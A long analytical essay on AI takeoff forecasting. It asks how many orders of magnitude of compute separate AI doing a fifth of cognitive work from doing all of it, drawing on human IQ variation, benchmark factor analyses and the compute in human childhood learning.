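Mental abilities also share causes, including health, schooling and the condition of the brain's cells. In AI, the shared causes are network size, the amount of training data and the quality of the training method. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3 on both halves of the SAT, and Alexander attributes this kind of progress to larger networks and more data. Researchers who tried to build in expert knowledge of language, one subject at a time, did worse.

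Someone who expects a narrow gap between partial and full automation can also point out that people's brains are all roughly the same size and design, yet some people can hold very few jobs and others could learn almost any. So a small difference in the factors that many abilities share seems to make a large difference to what a mind can do, and a small increase in compute might take AI across the same range.

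The first step is plausible, at least for language models built and trained in similar ways. But skills that improve together can still improve slowly. All skills might follow the same curve, for example, and still need 8 orders of magnitude more compute to go from useless to excellent. The case for a narrow gap therefore depends on the second step, which is about how steep the curve is.

### What g leaves out

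A correlation describes differences between people, so it can't reveal an ability that everyone has to the same degree. Suppose a fleet of delivery vans are all the same model, but the more worn ones are slower on hills, on motorways and when fully loaded. An analyst who saw only their journey times would find a general factor, wear, but would not find the engine's contribution because every van has the same engine.

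The core of general reasoning that Ruthenis and Byrnes describe would be shared by everyone. If it added 80 points to every person's score on every test, the correlations between tests would be the same as if it added nothing. Finding g, the general factor inferred from those correlations, is therefore no evidence that a core exists. Nor would people be shown to lack a core if g were just a summary of many small causes.

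g also varies smoothly. People fall at every level of it, with no empty stretch between those who can reason about unfamiliar problems and those who cannot. Part of this smoothness is artificial, because test makers adjust IQ scores to follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 points. But people with middling scores do exist, and they can do a middling range of things. If there is a sharp threshold, it probably lies below nearly everyone. Human differences would then show how much ability varies beyond the threshold and reveal nothing about how quickly a system can cross it.

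The other limit is that people share one brain design. Nearly everyone who takes an intelligence test has a working long-term memory, can follow speech and can pursue a goal for an afternoon. The correlations that psychologists measure depend on these shared abilities, but an AI system may completely lack one of them. A language model with no lasting memory might pass a law exam and still be unable to follow a client's case for six months, which a human lawyer with the same exam result could almost certainly do.

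### From brain size to orders of magnitude

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* uses human differences to estimate the steepness of the curve. Studies of brain volume led him to guess that a brain 10% larger brings about 4.5 more IQ points. A tenfold increase in size is roughly 24 increases of 10% in a row, so

24 × 4.5 ≈ 110 IQ points

That is the range from an IQ of 45 to 155. Davidson judged that a mind at the bottom could do less than 20% of cognitive tasks and a mind at the top could do nearly all of them.

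He then treats a tenfold larger brain as equivalent to a tenfold larger AI model. A larger model also needs more training data to make good use of its size. If it gets ten times as much data, and each piece takes ten times as much compute to process, training takes 100 times as much compute. The whole range from 45 to 155 then corresponds to two orders of magnitude of training compute.

Davidson could easily have made two choices differently. People with larger brains don't live through more experience than anyone else, so a brain ten times the size would use only ten times as much computation over a lifetime, which would lower his estimate for the range from 2 OOMs to 1. The relevant range might also run only from 70 to 125, which would halve the estimate. With both changes, the gap falls to 0.5 OOMs. Davidson also noted that larger brains seem to pack their neurons less densely. Correcting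 for this would raise the 4.5 points to about 5.8 and lower the original estimate of 2 OOMs to about 1.6, but he left the correction out.

A very different figure comes from comparing AI models with one another. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at that AI safety organisation, guesses that each OOM of effective compute moves AI up by about 1.2 standard deviations among the people in a profession. Since 110 IQ points are 7.3 standard deviations, the same range would take

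7.3 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 6 OOMs

His evidence includes exams for which the spread of human scores is known. GPT-4 outscored GPT-3.5 by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.2 on the American law school admission test and 1.9 on a school calculus exam. He estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute. OpenAI's later reasoning models show a similar pattern. The steps from o1-preview to o1 and from o1 to o3 each raised performance by about one standard deviation in competitive programming and in a mathematics competition, and each probably increased the compute used for reinforcement learning about tenfold.

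The table converts the different rates into the compute needed to cross the wide and the narrow IQ range.

| Basis | Standard deviations per OOM | IQ 45 to 155 | IQ 70 to 125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size, with training compute proportional to size | 7.3 | 1 OOM | 0.5 OOMs |
| Brain size, with training compute rising as the square of size | 3.6 | 2 OOMs | 1 OOM |
| AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go from scratch | 2 to 4 | 1.8 to 3.7 OOMs | 0.9 to 1.8 OOMs |
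| Greenblatt's overall guess for AI | 1.2 | 6.1 OOMs | 3.1 OOMs |

### Why the two estimates disagree

The difference between 2 and 6 OOMs arises because Greenblatt gives the brain calculation less weight than the record of AI models. His own version of that calculation gave 3 to 6 standard deviations per OOM, close to Davidson's figures.

There are good reasons to discount this estimate. Ageing shrinks the brain and also lowers test scores in other ways, and harmful mutations may do the same, so part of the correlation between brain size and IQ is probably not caused by size. The correlation is also weak, and the estimate is sensitive to its exact value. Greenblatt assumes that a brain one standard deviation larger (about 12%) brings 0.3 standard deviations of IQ. If training compute rises with the square of size, crossing the wide range then takes 2.4 OOMs. Astral Codex Ten gives a correlation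 of about 0.2, which would raise this to 3.6 OOMs. The estimate also extrapolates far beyond the data. If 12% is one standard deviation, nearly everyone's brain is within a factor of two of everyone else's, but the estimate requires a factor of ten.

Greenblatt's figure describes AI that is already about as good as top experts. He does not extend it down to an IQ of 45, and doing so is questionable. He also combines the spread of ability within professions with the spread among exam takers, and he warns of "huge error bars". The exams contain the kind of question that language models handle best, and progress on other kinds of work could be slower or faster.

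Greenblatt's figure of 1.2 standard deviations per OOM assumes that developers use some of the improvement to run three times as many copies of the AI at 1.25 times the speed. If they put all of it into ability instead, crossing the range would take fewer than 6 OOMs. This correction is probably modest, because the exam comparison that supports the figure included no such gain in copies or speed. GPT-4 cost about 20 times as much per token (a word or piece of a word) as GPT-3.5 when each came out. Greenblatt also suspects that counting in standard deviations makes progress look too fast near the top of the human range, where AI has historically taken longer to overtake the best people. Adjusting for that would raise the estimated number of OOMs.

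Brains may gain more from extra size than today's networks do because they learn better. Greenblatt expects AI to move towards the brain's steeper curve eventually, at least once it is well beyond human level. If someone found a training method as good as the brain's before then, as Byrnes expects, the lower estimates would become more relevant. For systems like today's language models, an estimate from language models seems the better guide, which makes 6 OOMs more believable than 2.

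### Why a calculator breaks the analogy

All of these conversions assume that a machine can have an IQ. The score works for people because their results on a few tests predict how they will do on the rest. A person who can multiply two seven-digit numbers mentally can usually also read a contract and plan a journey. A pocket calculator can only do the multiplication, so its IQ would be far above 155 or far below 45, depending on the question.

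Davidson's calculation assumes an AI that starts with exactly the abilities of a person with an IQ of 45 and then improves at everything at the same rate. AI's comparative advantages make that unrealistic. Comparisons between species have the same problem, since people aren't better than chimpanzees at everything. Davidson's estimates also range from 1–2 OOMs for chimpanzees and people to 4–6 OOMs for rats and people.

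The steeper the curve, the less AI's unevenness widens the gap. Suppose an AI's weakest important skill lags 3 standard deviations behind its strongest. The AI then has to improve by 10.3 standard deviations, instead of 7.3, between the point where its strongest skill enters the human range and the point where its weakest leaves it. At 3.6 standard deviations per OOM, the gap grows from 2 OOMs to at most 2.8, which is in line with the 2 to 3 that Davidson settled on after allowing for AI's uneven strengths. At Greenblatt's 1.2 standard deviations per OOM, the same unevenness could widen the gap from about 6 OOMs to as much as 8.6.

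## The general factor in AI test scores

An IQ score calibrated on people means little for a machine, but researchers can look for a general factor in AI systems' scores. They treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks) as a test. Then they calculate how strongly scores on each pair of benchmarks correlate across models. If models that are better at mathematics also tend to be better at law and programming, the correlations are positive, as they are among people.

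The usual summary is the first principal component, the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. If K benchmarks all correlate with one another at r,

share of variance on the first component = (1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

With five benchmarks, the share is 20% if they are unrelated, 60% if they correlate at 0.5 and 100% if they correlate perfectly. Some researchers instead use factor analysis, which sets aside the part of each score that is specific to one test. Their percentages are therefore only roughly comparable with these.

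A high share means that one number describes the differences between models well. As with people, it doesn't explain why.

### From three factors to one

The first study of this kind, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.56 on average. Three factors, which the researchers called comprehension, language modelling (predicting text) and reasoning, accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. Models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better but predict text worse, so the abilities did not always improve together.

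The evidence for a separate reasoning factor is thin, though. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored above 3 on it, and no other model scored above 1.04. Those two account for nearly four fifths of the variance in reasoning scores. The three factors also correlated with one another, at 0.22 to 0.51, so a weaker general factor could underlie them.

Studies with more models have found one dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, took 3,862 models from Hugging Face and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. Scores on their 12 tests correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for typical human tests, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. However, nine of the 12 tests came from a single benchmark, MMLU. An early version of the same preprint, with a different title and dataset,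 reported 85%, so the figure depends a good deal on which models and tests researchers choose.

Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" because it may reflect achievement rather than intelligence. Achievement means expertise that a model acquired in training, while intelligence would let it solve problems unlike any it had seen. They leave open which of the two the factor reflects. The answer matters for the gap between partial and full automation because a model with broad achievement might still need separate training for every new kind of work.

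Two studies found even larger factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *AGC-Bench* (2026), a set of creativity tests, reports 81.5% for 83 models in six creative domains. This factor remained after the researchers controlled for scores on a reasoning test based on letter-string analogies, and they concluded that it did not reflect reasoning ability alone.

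That check is weak, because one short test measures general capability imperfectly. Suppose the creativity scores reflect only general capability and random noise, and the analogy test correlates with general capability at 0.7. Removing the analogy score would still leave a factor that explains about 70% of the remaining variance.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, reports the largest share of variance explained by the first component, at 90%. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but the 90% figure comes from only the 19 models with scores on all five of his main benchmarks. The paper has some errors of detail. For example, it reports 28 positive correlations among six benchmarks, but six benchmarks form only 15 pairs.

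The first component's share of the variance is lower when the tests are more varied. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied the same method to the data behind Epoch's index of AI capabilities, which drew on 39 benchmarks. The first component explained about half the variance. A second component, barely distinguishable from noise, gave high scores to models that did well at computer-based office tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were versions of Claude, which explains "Claudiness" in the title.

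| Study | Models | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | three factors: 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | one factor: 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | one factor: 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | one factor: 81.5% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | first component: 90% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | drawn from 39 | first component: about 50% |

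### Later models are better at everything

In a primary school, children with bigger feet know more words, because both feet and vocabularies grow with age. Release date can create a similar correlation between AI test scores. If a developer releases one model a year, and the models' scores for translation and chess both rise by about 20 points a year for unrelated reasons, the two scores will be correlated across those models.

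| Year | Translation | Chess | Translation, trend removed | Chess, trend removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 25 | 18 | +5 | −2 |
| 2023 | 35 | 46 | −5 | +6 |
| 2024 | 55 | 54 | −5 | −6 |
| 2025 | 85 | 82 | +5 | +2 |

The two scores correlate at 0.96, and the first component accounts for 98% of the variance. The general factor in this example comes entirely from the trend over time. Subtracting that trend reduces the correlation to exactly 0 and the first component's share to 50%, the lowest possible with two tests.

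Real benchmarks share more than a trend over time. In Krakauer's data, release date explains between 47% and 72% of the variance in each of the five main benchmarks. If release date were all they had in common, they would correlate at about 0.6 and the first component would account for about 68% of the variance, but it accounts for 90%. When Krakauer removed a straight-line trend from each benchmark, the first component still accounted for 77% of the remaining variance. With unrelated benchmarks, it would rarely account for more than about 40% in a sample that small.

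Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to correlate more strongly. The median correlation between model rankings on its benchmarks is 0.73. It is nearly as high for benchmarks from different categories (0.68) as for those from the same category (0.79), which is hard to explain if models' mathematical, programming and reasoning skills develop independently.

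However, if one underlying ability really has improved over the years, removing the release-date trend also removes much of that improvement. The adjusted share may therefore understate how much the benchmarks have in common, although the raw share probably exaggerates it.

### Size, shared data and targeted training

Models released in the same month can differ enormously in size, which could explain much of the remaining factor. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) built a statistical model to separate size from capability. In this structured capabilities model, a language model's size influences several capabilities, which determine its test scores, with some measurement error. When he fitted it to a large collection of benchmark results, the dominant factor that ordinary factor analysis produces disappeared, and he concluded that it had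 mostly been a proxy for size. His model also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a method based on scaling laws.

A psychologist looking for a distinct reasoning ability would treat model size as a confound, but size is closer to what we want to measure when studying the gap, because larger models take more compute to train. Kearns's result supports the idea that more compute improves many abilities at once. Both camps can accept this idea, because it leaves open how much compute those improvements take.

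Ilić and Gignac's results give some evidence against a threshold beyond which general ability takes off. Their general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). It rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters, levelled off until about 20 billion, and rose only gradually beyond 30 billion. A threshold would have produced a slow rise followed by a steep one. However, parameter count is a poor measure of training compute, and few of the models were very large.

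The models also learn from much of the same internet text. A developer that trains on more of it gives its model more law, chemistry and programming, so these scores would rise together even if the model learned each subject separately. Developers also know which benchmarks customers and journalists look at. A company with a large budget can work on all of them, and its model will then score higher on every test than the model of a small company that can work on none.

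Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In the "contingent" world, developers must work on each skill separately, but they work on all of them because customers want them all. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and computer use and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

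The deep world would fit the view that there is a core of general reasoning, while in the contingent world coverage would rise only in the jobs developers had paid to train for. Epoch AI suggests distinguishing the two by checking whether general capability predicts scores on benchmarks that measure something unusual. But outsiders don't know what developers trained their models on, so they can't be sure that a task is unusual for a particular model.

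### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because benchmark scores are so strongly correlated, Epoch AI combines them into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index, it draws on 41 benchmarks. Few models have taken all of them, since old models score close to zero on new benchmarks and new models get almost everything right on old ones. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains, comes from educational testing, where examiners often have to compare students who sat different papers. It estimates how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is on the same scale:

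expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The scale has no natural units, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and an a of 0.2, a model at 130 would score 12%, one at 140 would score 50%, and one at 150 would score 88%.

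The method assumes a single scale, so the index can't be used as evidence that capability has only one dimension. The scale also doesn't apply to people. Most people find simple visual puzzles easy and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models have done well on the science questions and struggled with the puzzles.

GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. Epoch AI first found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. It notes that growth in METR's measure of how long a task AI agents can complete also sped up, by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI later estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year.

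These rates are per year, whereas the gap depends on points gained per order of magnitude of effective compute. Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of programming models that Alibaba trained in much the same way at several sizes, gives a rough idea of that number. If training compute is proportional to size, the scores imply the following gains.

| Increase in size (billions of parameters) | Increase in index score | Points per OOM of compute |
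|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 | 102.4 to 107.2 | 16 |
| 3 to 7 | 107.2 to 112.7 | 15 |
| 7 to 14 | 112.7 to 116.1 | 11 |
| 14 to 32 | 116.1 to 119.2 | 9 |

The gains shrink steadily, but the models are small and each score is uncertain by several points. Nobody has established how many index points separate 20% coverage from 100%, so the table can't be used to estimate the gap.

### What a threshold would look like in the scores

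If some models had a core of general reasoning and others didn't, the first group should score much higher on nearly every benchmark. The index would jump when the first such model appeared.

The share of variance on the first component would also change, first rising and then falling as more models acquired the core. Suppose the core adds 30 points to a model's score on each of five benchmarks, and the scores are otherwise unrelated, with a standard deviation of 10 points. When no model has the core, the first component accounts for 20% of the variance. When half the models have it, the benchmarks correlate at 0.69 and the share is 75%. Once every model has it, the share returns to 20%. A falling share is therefore not by itself evidence against a threshold.

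Krakauer's results have roughly that shape. He divided the models into four periods and analysed four benchmarks in each.

| Period | Models | Share on the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

He attributes the rise to the years when every developer was building larger versions of the same kind of model, and the fall to reasoning models, tools and specialised training. This would explain both changes without a threshold. But the figures for the first and last periods mean very little. The first period has only four models, which can't produce more than three components, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variance even in random data. The fall from 92% to 80% is based on comparing eight models with seven. By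 the last period, the best models were also close to full marks on some of these benchmarks, which makes the remaining differences harder to interpret. When Krakauer added models one at a time to a growing sample, the first component's share of the variance stayed above 90% throughout.

He also found that the five main benchmarks correlated at −0.24 on average after he removed the general component. He concluded that models gain some skills at the expense of others, but the negative average is not evidence of such a trade-off. The benchmarks contribute almost equally to the general component, so removing it forces what remains of each model's scores to add up to about zero. This alone produces an average correlation of about −1 ÷ (5 − 1) = −0.25. It is more informative that competition mathematics remained positively correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

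There is better evidence of a break in level. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to past scores and checked how well each predicted later ones. On three of four measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks), the best fit was two separate trends, with reasoning models starting at a higher level and then improving two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so the break may be less sharp than the best fit suggests.

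DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 on the ECI, and R1, which DeepSeek made by adding reinforcement learning to the same base model, scored 140. The extra training took far less compute than training the base model, but the gain of about 7 points equals more than a year of progress at the pace of models without reasoning. This jump is a problem for gradualists, because effective compute based on the cost of the training run hardly changed. They can reply that the new method was an algorithmic improvement, which would count as additional effective compute.

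The jump was also uneven. The fourth measure in Epoch AI's analysis showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI had only about a year of scores for it from before reasoning models. That measure came from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual programming problems on which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks like these. The measures that did accelerate consist largely of mathematics and programming, where software can check answers automatically and developers have invested heavily. If the models had gained a new core of general reasoning, it should have helped with WeirdML too.

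The models also don't fall into two groups. Between GPT-4's 126 and Claude Fable 5's 162, neighbouring ECI scores are at most about 2 points apart. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because developers often train smaller models on the output of larger ones, which could later fill in a gap. Record scores also rose by a few points at a time, with no jump large enough to separate partial from full automation.

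These results are evidence against the idea that language models have already crossed a threshold in one large step. They can't rule out a threshold that models have yet to reach, which Byrnes expects.

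## The argument from one brain that can learn any occupation

Another argument for a narrow gap is based on what an AI system can learn, rather than what test scores show it can already do. A school leaver who becomes a plumber might have trained as a lawyer or a physicist instead, with the same brain and the same childhood. Only her last few years of learning would have been different. If AI training is divided similarly, most of the compute goes to general learning that all occupations share, and a system with enough compute for one occupation has nearly enough for all of them.

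The argument has three premises:

1. A brain of one size and design can learn any occupation after one ordinary childhood.
2. Learning the occupation takes little computation compared with the childhood.
3. An AI's training costs would divide between general learning and particular jobs in much the same way.

It doesn't matter here whether the brain runs the single learning algorithm that Byrnes describes or consists of many specialised parts, as long as the whole can learn any job.

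### Where the argument comes from

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, a supplement to their 2025 book. They point out that more or less the same genes that gave people brains for chipping handaxes also gave them brains that invented agriculture, guns and nuclear reactors. Neuroscientists have found no special brain area for building nuclear reactors. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intelligence has an underlying pattern that science could eventually understand. They don't use the observation to estimate how much compute separates partial from full automation.

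Davidson credits the researcher Carl Shulman with many of the core ideas in his report. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman compared a larger brain to a larger AI model and a longer childhood to a longer training run. Humans have larger brains and longer childhoods than chimpanzees. He cited the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who counted the neurons in the brains of many species and described the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. If Shulman is right, much of a person's ability to learn physics comes from extra computation that also helps her learn plumbing.

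### The compute in a childhood and in a job

Comparing the two stages of learning requires a figure for how much computation a brain does. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, concluded that, more likely than not, 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. He found anything from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second plausible.

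Twenty years contain about 630 million seconds, and 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work, contain about 14 million. At 10^15 FLOP per second,

childhood ≈ 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP

job training ≈ 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP

Training for a job therefore takes about 2% as much computation as growing up.

Ajeya Cotra used almost the same calculation in her forecasts of when advanced AI might arrive. According to *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, she counted 30 years instead of 20 and got 10^24 FLOP, which would have cost about $10 million in 2019. She gave this estimate only 5% of the weight in her forecast. Her caution was sensible. The largest training run that Davidson knew of in 2022 used about five childhoods' worth of compute, yet nobody had built an AI that could learn any occupation. Either the training methods of the time used compute much less efficiently than brains do, or brains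 start with advantages that the calculation leaves out.

The childhood figure is therefore an unreliable estimate of how much compute AGI needs. But the argument for a narrow gap depends on ratios, which are more reliable. If a brain's true speed is 10^13 or 10^17 FLOP per second, the compute estimates for childhood and job training change by the same factor, and job training still takes 2% as much compute as childhood.

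### Why the number of occupations hardly matters

Nobody has time to learn every occupation. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database, lists roughly 900, and learning them at 4,000 hours each would take one person 1,800 working years. An AI has no such limit, because developers can do a system's general training once and then train copies of it for different jobs.

If all occupations count equally, 20% coverage means 180 of the 900. Learning 180 on top of one shared childhood takes about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and learning all 900 takes 1.4 × 10^25, or about 4 times as much. The table shows that this ratio depends little on the details.

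| Assumption | All 900 occupations compared with 180 | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Shared childhood, 4,000 hours per job | 4.2 times | 0.6 OOMs |
| Shared childhood, 400 hours per job because skills overlap | 2.2 times | 0.3 OOMs |
| Shared childhood, counting every second of the two years, including sleep | 4.8 times | 0.7 OOMs |
| A separate childhood for every job | 5 times | 0.7 OOMs |

There is a simple reason why the ratio never exceeds 5. If the shared learning takes S and each of N occupations takes a further J,

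compute for all ÷ compute for a fifth = (S + N × J) ÷ (S + 0.2 × N × J)

The ratio is exactly 5 when there is no shared learning (S = 0), and any shared learning lowers it. The upper limit would still be 5 if the economy had 90,000 occupations. If the gap is measured by the largest single training run instead of the total, it disappears, because each copy needs only one childhood and one job.

Even for Drexler's specialised services, which have no shared stage, the compute gap only reaches the full 0.7 OOMs. So a long list of jobs that AI has yet to learn can't by itself produce a gap of even one OOM.

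AI might also need a far longer general education than people do. Shulman points out that under the Chinchilla results, which indicate how much data a network of a given size should train on, a network the size of a human brain would use compute most efficiently with many millions of years of education. It could learn from less, but the figure suggests that brains learn from unusually little experience. Longer general training makes the extra compute for more occupations an even smaller share of the total. If general training took 10^26 FLOP and each job took the same 1.4 × 10^22 as before, learning 900 occupations would take only 10% more compute than learning 180 (0.04 OOMs).

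### Only large differences in difficulty make a wide gap

The limit of 5 is based on the assumption that every occupation takes the same amount of learning. O*NET sorts occupations into five groups by how much preparation they need. Preparation takes from a short demonstration to about three months in the lowest group, and more than four years in the highest.

If the longest preparation is ten years of full-time work, or 20,000 hours, it is 40 times as long as three months, a difference of 1.6 OOMs in job training alone. But every worker also has a childhood, which uses far more computation than the job training, so a person who trains for ten years uses only about 11% more computation in total than one who trains for three months.

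Pay varies much more. In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an interview by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Shulman says wages can double with a university degree and quadruple with a graduate degree, compared with some high school. Someone who stays in education until 25 instead of 17 has used about 1.5 times as much computation, or 0.17 orders of magnitude more. Part of the pay difference exists because people who take graduate degrees already differed from their classmates. But Davidson's measure of coverage weights tasks by pay, and people need only slightly more total learning to do even the well-paid tasks.

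The same arithmetic gives a gap of several OOMs only if at least one occupation is enormously harder than the rest. In the next table, 899 occupations take 4,000 hours of brain-like learning each, and the last one takes some multiple of that.

| Learning needed for the hardest occupation | Compute for all 900 | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The same as the others | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.6 OOMs |
| 1,000 times as much | 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.9 OOMs |
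| 10,000 times as much | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.7 OOMs |
| 1,000,000 times as much | 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP | 3.7 OOMs |

A person would need 4 billion hours to master the occupation in the last row, and no human occupation takes anywhere near that long. No job is orders of magnitude harder than another for a human brain to learn. Gradualists who expect a gap of 4 or 5 orders of magnitude between partial and full automation therefore have to explain why difficulty should vary so much more for machines.

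### Enough compute for a job may be far too much

One explanation is that brains are oversized for most jobs. A human brain can learn to sort parcels, which shows that a childhood's worth of computation is enough for the job, but not that the job requires that much. Carlsmith mentions in his own estimates that it is generally easier to show that some amount of computation is enough than to show that a task strictly requires it.

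Parcel sorters have full-sized brains because brain size does not depend on occupation, so nobody can observe how well a person with a brain a hundredth of the size would do the job. The closest comparison is with animals. The *Takeoff speeds report* considers rats, whose brains have about a hundredth as many synapses as ours. Davidson doesn't find it crazy that rats could do 20% of cognitive tasks if evolution had selected them for that work, though he finds a comparison with chimpanzees more plausible.

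Suppose a network with a hundredth of a brain's computing speed could learn the easiest 180 occupations in the usual number of years, while learning all 900 required a network with a brain's full computing speed. Learning the easy occupations would take 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP and learning the full set would take 1.4 × 10^25, a gap of 2.6 orders of magnitude. The evidence from humans would be the same, because people would still use a full-sized brain to learn even the easy jobs.

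The length of childhood doesn't measure what jobs require either, because it evolved long before modern occupations existed. Shulman explains it largely by the risk of dying young. If a small animal has a 50% chance of dying every three months, only about one in a thousand survives a childhood of 30 months, so a long period of learning is rarely worthwhile. Humans are large and long-lived, and they can learn a great deal from the people around them, so they benefit from learning for longer.

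The human brain puts an upper limit on how much compute the hardest jobs need, at least for software as good as the brain's. But the width of the gap also depends on how early AI can do the easiest fifth of the work, and the argument can't establish that this happens late. This is probably its most serious weakness, because it remains even if AI learns exactly as people do.

### People who cannot learn every job

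The first premise is also false as a statement about individuals. Many people who want to become physicists fail. Tobias Wolfram ranked 360 professions in 2023 and found that average scores on mental tests differ between them. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson argued in 1997 that more complex jobs demand greater general ability, partly because workers must learn and solve problems with less instruction.

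US law bars the military from enlisting anyone who scores below the 10th percentile on its entrance test. Between 1966 and 1971, the Defense Department lowered its standards under Project 100,000 and admitted more than 300,000 men, most of whom had scored between the 10th and 30th percentiles. Most of the men completed basic training, but they were more likely than other recruits to need extra help. This looks more like a gradual decline in how easily people learn than a sharp cutoff below which they can't learn a job.

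A defender of the argument can reply that it requires only one brain of roughly human size that can learn any given job, and many such brains exist. People who can't learn physics have brains of nearly the same size as people who can.

The differences between people also count against the argument. If two people have had nearly the same amount of computation and only one can learn physics, something other than the amount of computation matters a lot. It might be the quality of the brain's wiring or the absence of harmful mutations. An AI developer could have enough compute for every occupation and still lack whatever makes the difference. Better algorithms also count as effective compute, so the size of the remaining gap depends on how hard those algorithms are to find.

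The conversion rates for IQ give a rough idea of how much differences in ability might add. If the most demanding occupations require 2 standard deviations more ability than the least demanding, the difference is about 0.6 OOMs at Davidson's rate for brains and 1.7 OOMs at Greenblatt's rate for AI. Neither would produce a gap of 4 OOMs, but the second is much larger than one would infer from O*NET's training times.

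### Jobs that people shaped to fit themselves

Human occupations are kinds of work that people can learn in a few years. If some kind of work took 500 years to learn, no employer could hire anyone to do it, so it would not be an occupation. Employers also divide work into jobs that the available workers can manage. It is therefore not surprising that occupations are similarly difficult for people. That similarity comes from fitting jobs to people, so there is no reason for it to hold for a machine with different strengths.

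"Computer" was once a job title for people who did calculations by hand. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that the machines that replaced them used a tiny amount of computation compared with a human brain, because brains are badly set up for multiplying and dividing. If a person needs ten seconds to multiply two numbers, a brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second has used 10^16 operations on a problem that a machine solves with one. This gap of 16 orders of magnitude is in the computation needed to run a skill rather than learn it, but it shows that human effort can be a very poor predictor of machine effort.

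The same mismatch could make some work unusually compute-intensive for AI. If an AI needed 100 times as much computation as a person to learn accountancy, and a million times as much to learn plumbing, the two would be four orders of magnitude apart for the AI, even though a person could learn either in two years. Most of the gradualist evidence about comparative advantage concerns mismatches of this kind.

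One reply is that a few very easy tasks don't matter, since the gap starts only at 20% coverage. Human computers earned a small share of all wages, and automating their work left AI far short of a fifth of cognitive work. Shulman notes that the world now does billions of times as much arithmetic without anything like a billion times the benefit, because extra calculation is worth little when everything else stays the same. Doubling the number of people in an economy can double its output once buildings and machines catch up, but doubling the amount of computing has historically raised the computer industry's revenue by about 15%, or a fifth of a doubling. Shulman expects that figure to rise to a full doubling or more as AI becomes able to replace people across the economy.

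This reply works for the easy end of the range, but it may not hold for the few very hard tasks that set the gap's upper end. The brain shows that a physical system can learn those tasks with few resources, but AI can do the same only if its learning methods become about as good as the brain's on the tasks where it is now weakest.

### What evolution and teachers contribute

*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts two views of how much of the brain's ability is innate. On the "evolved modularity" view, evolution built most of our mental machinery, and learning mainly adapts it and fills it with data. On the "universal learner" view, the brain relies on a general learning system. The same brain regions take on the same functions in most people, and damage to one of them can cause a lasting, specific disability such as face blindness. Both facts are evidence for at least some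 innate specialisation.

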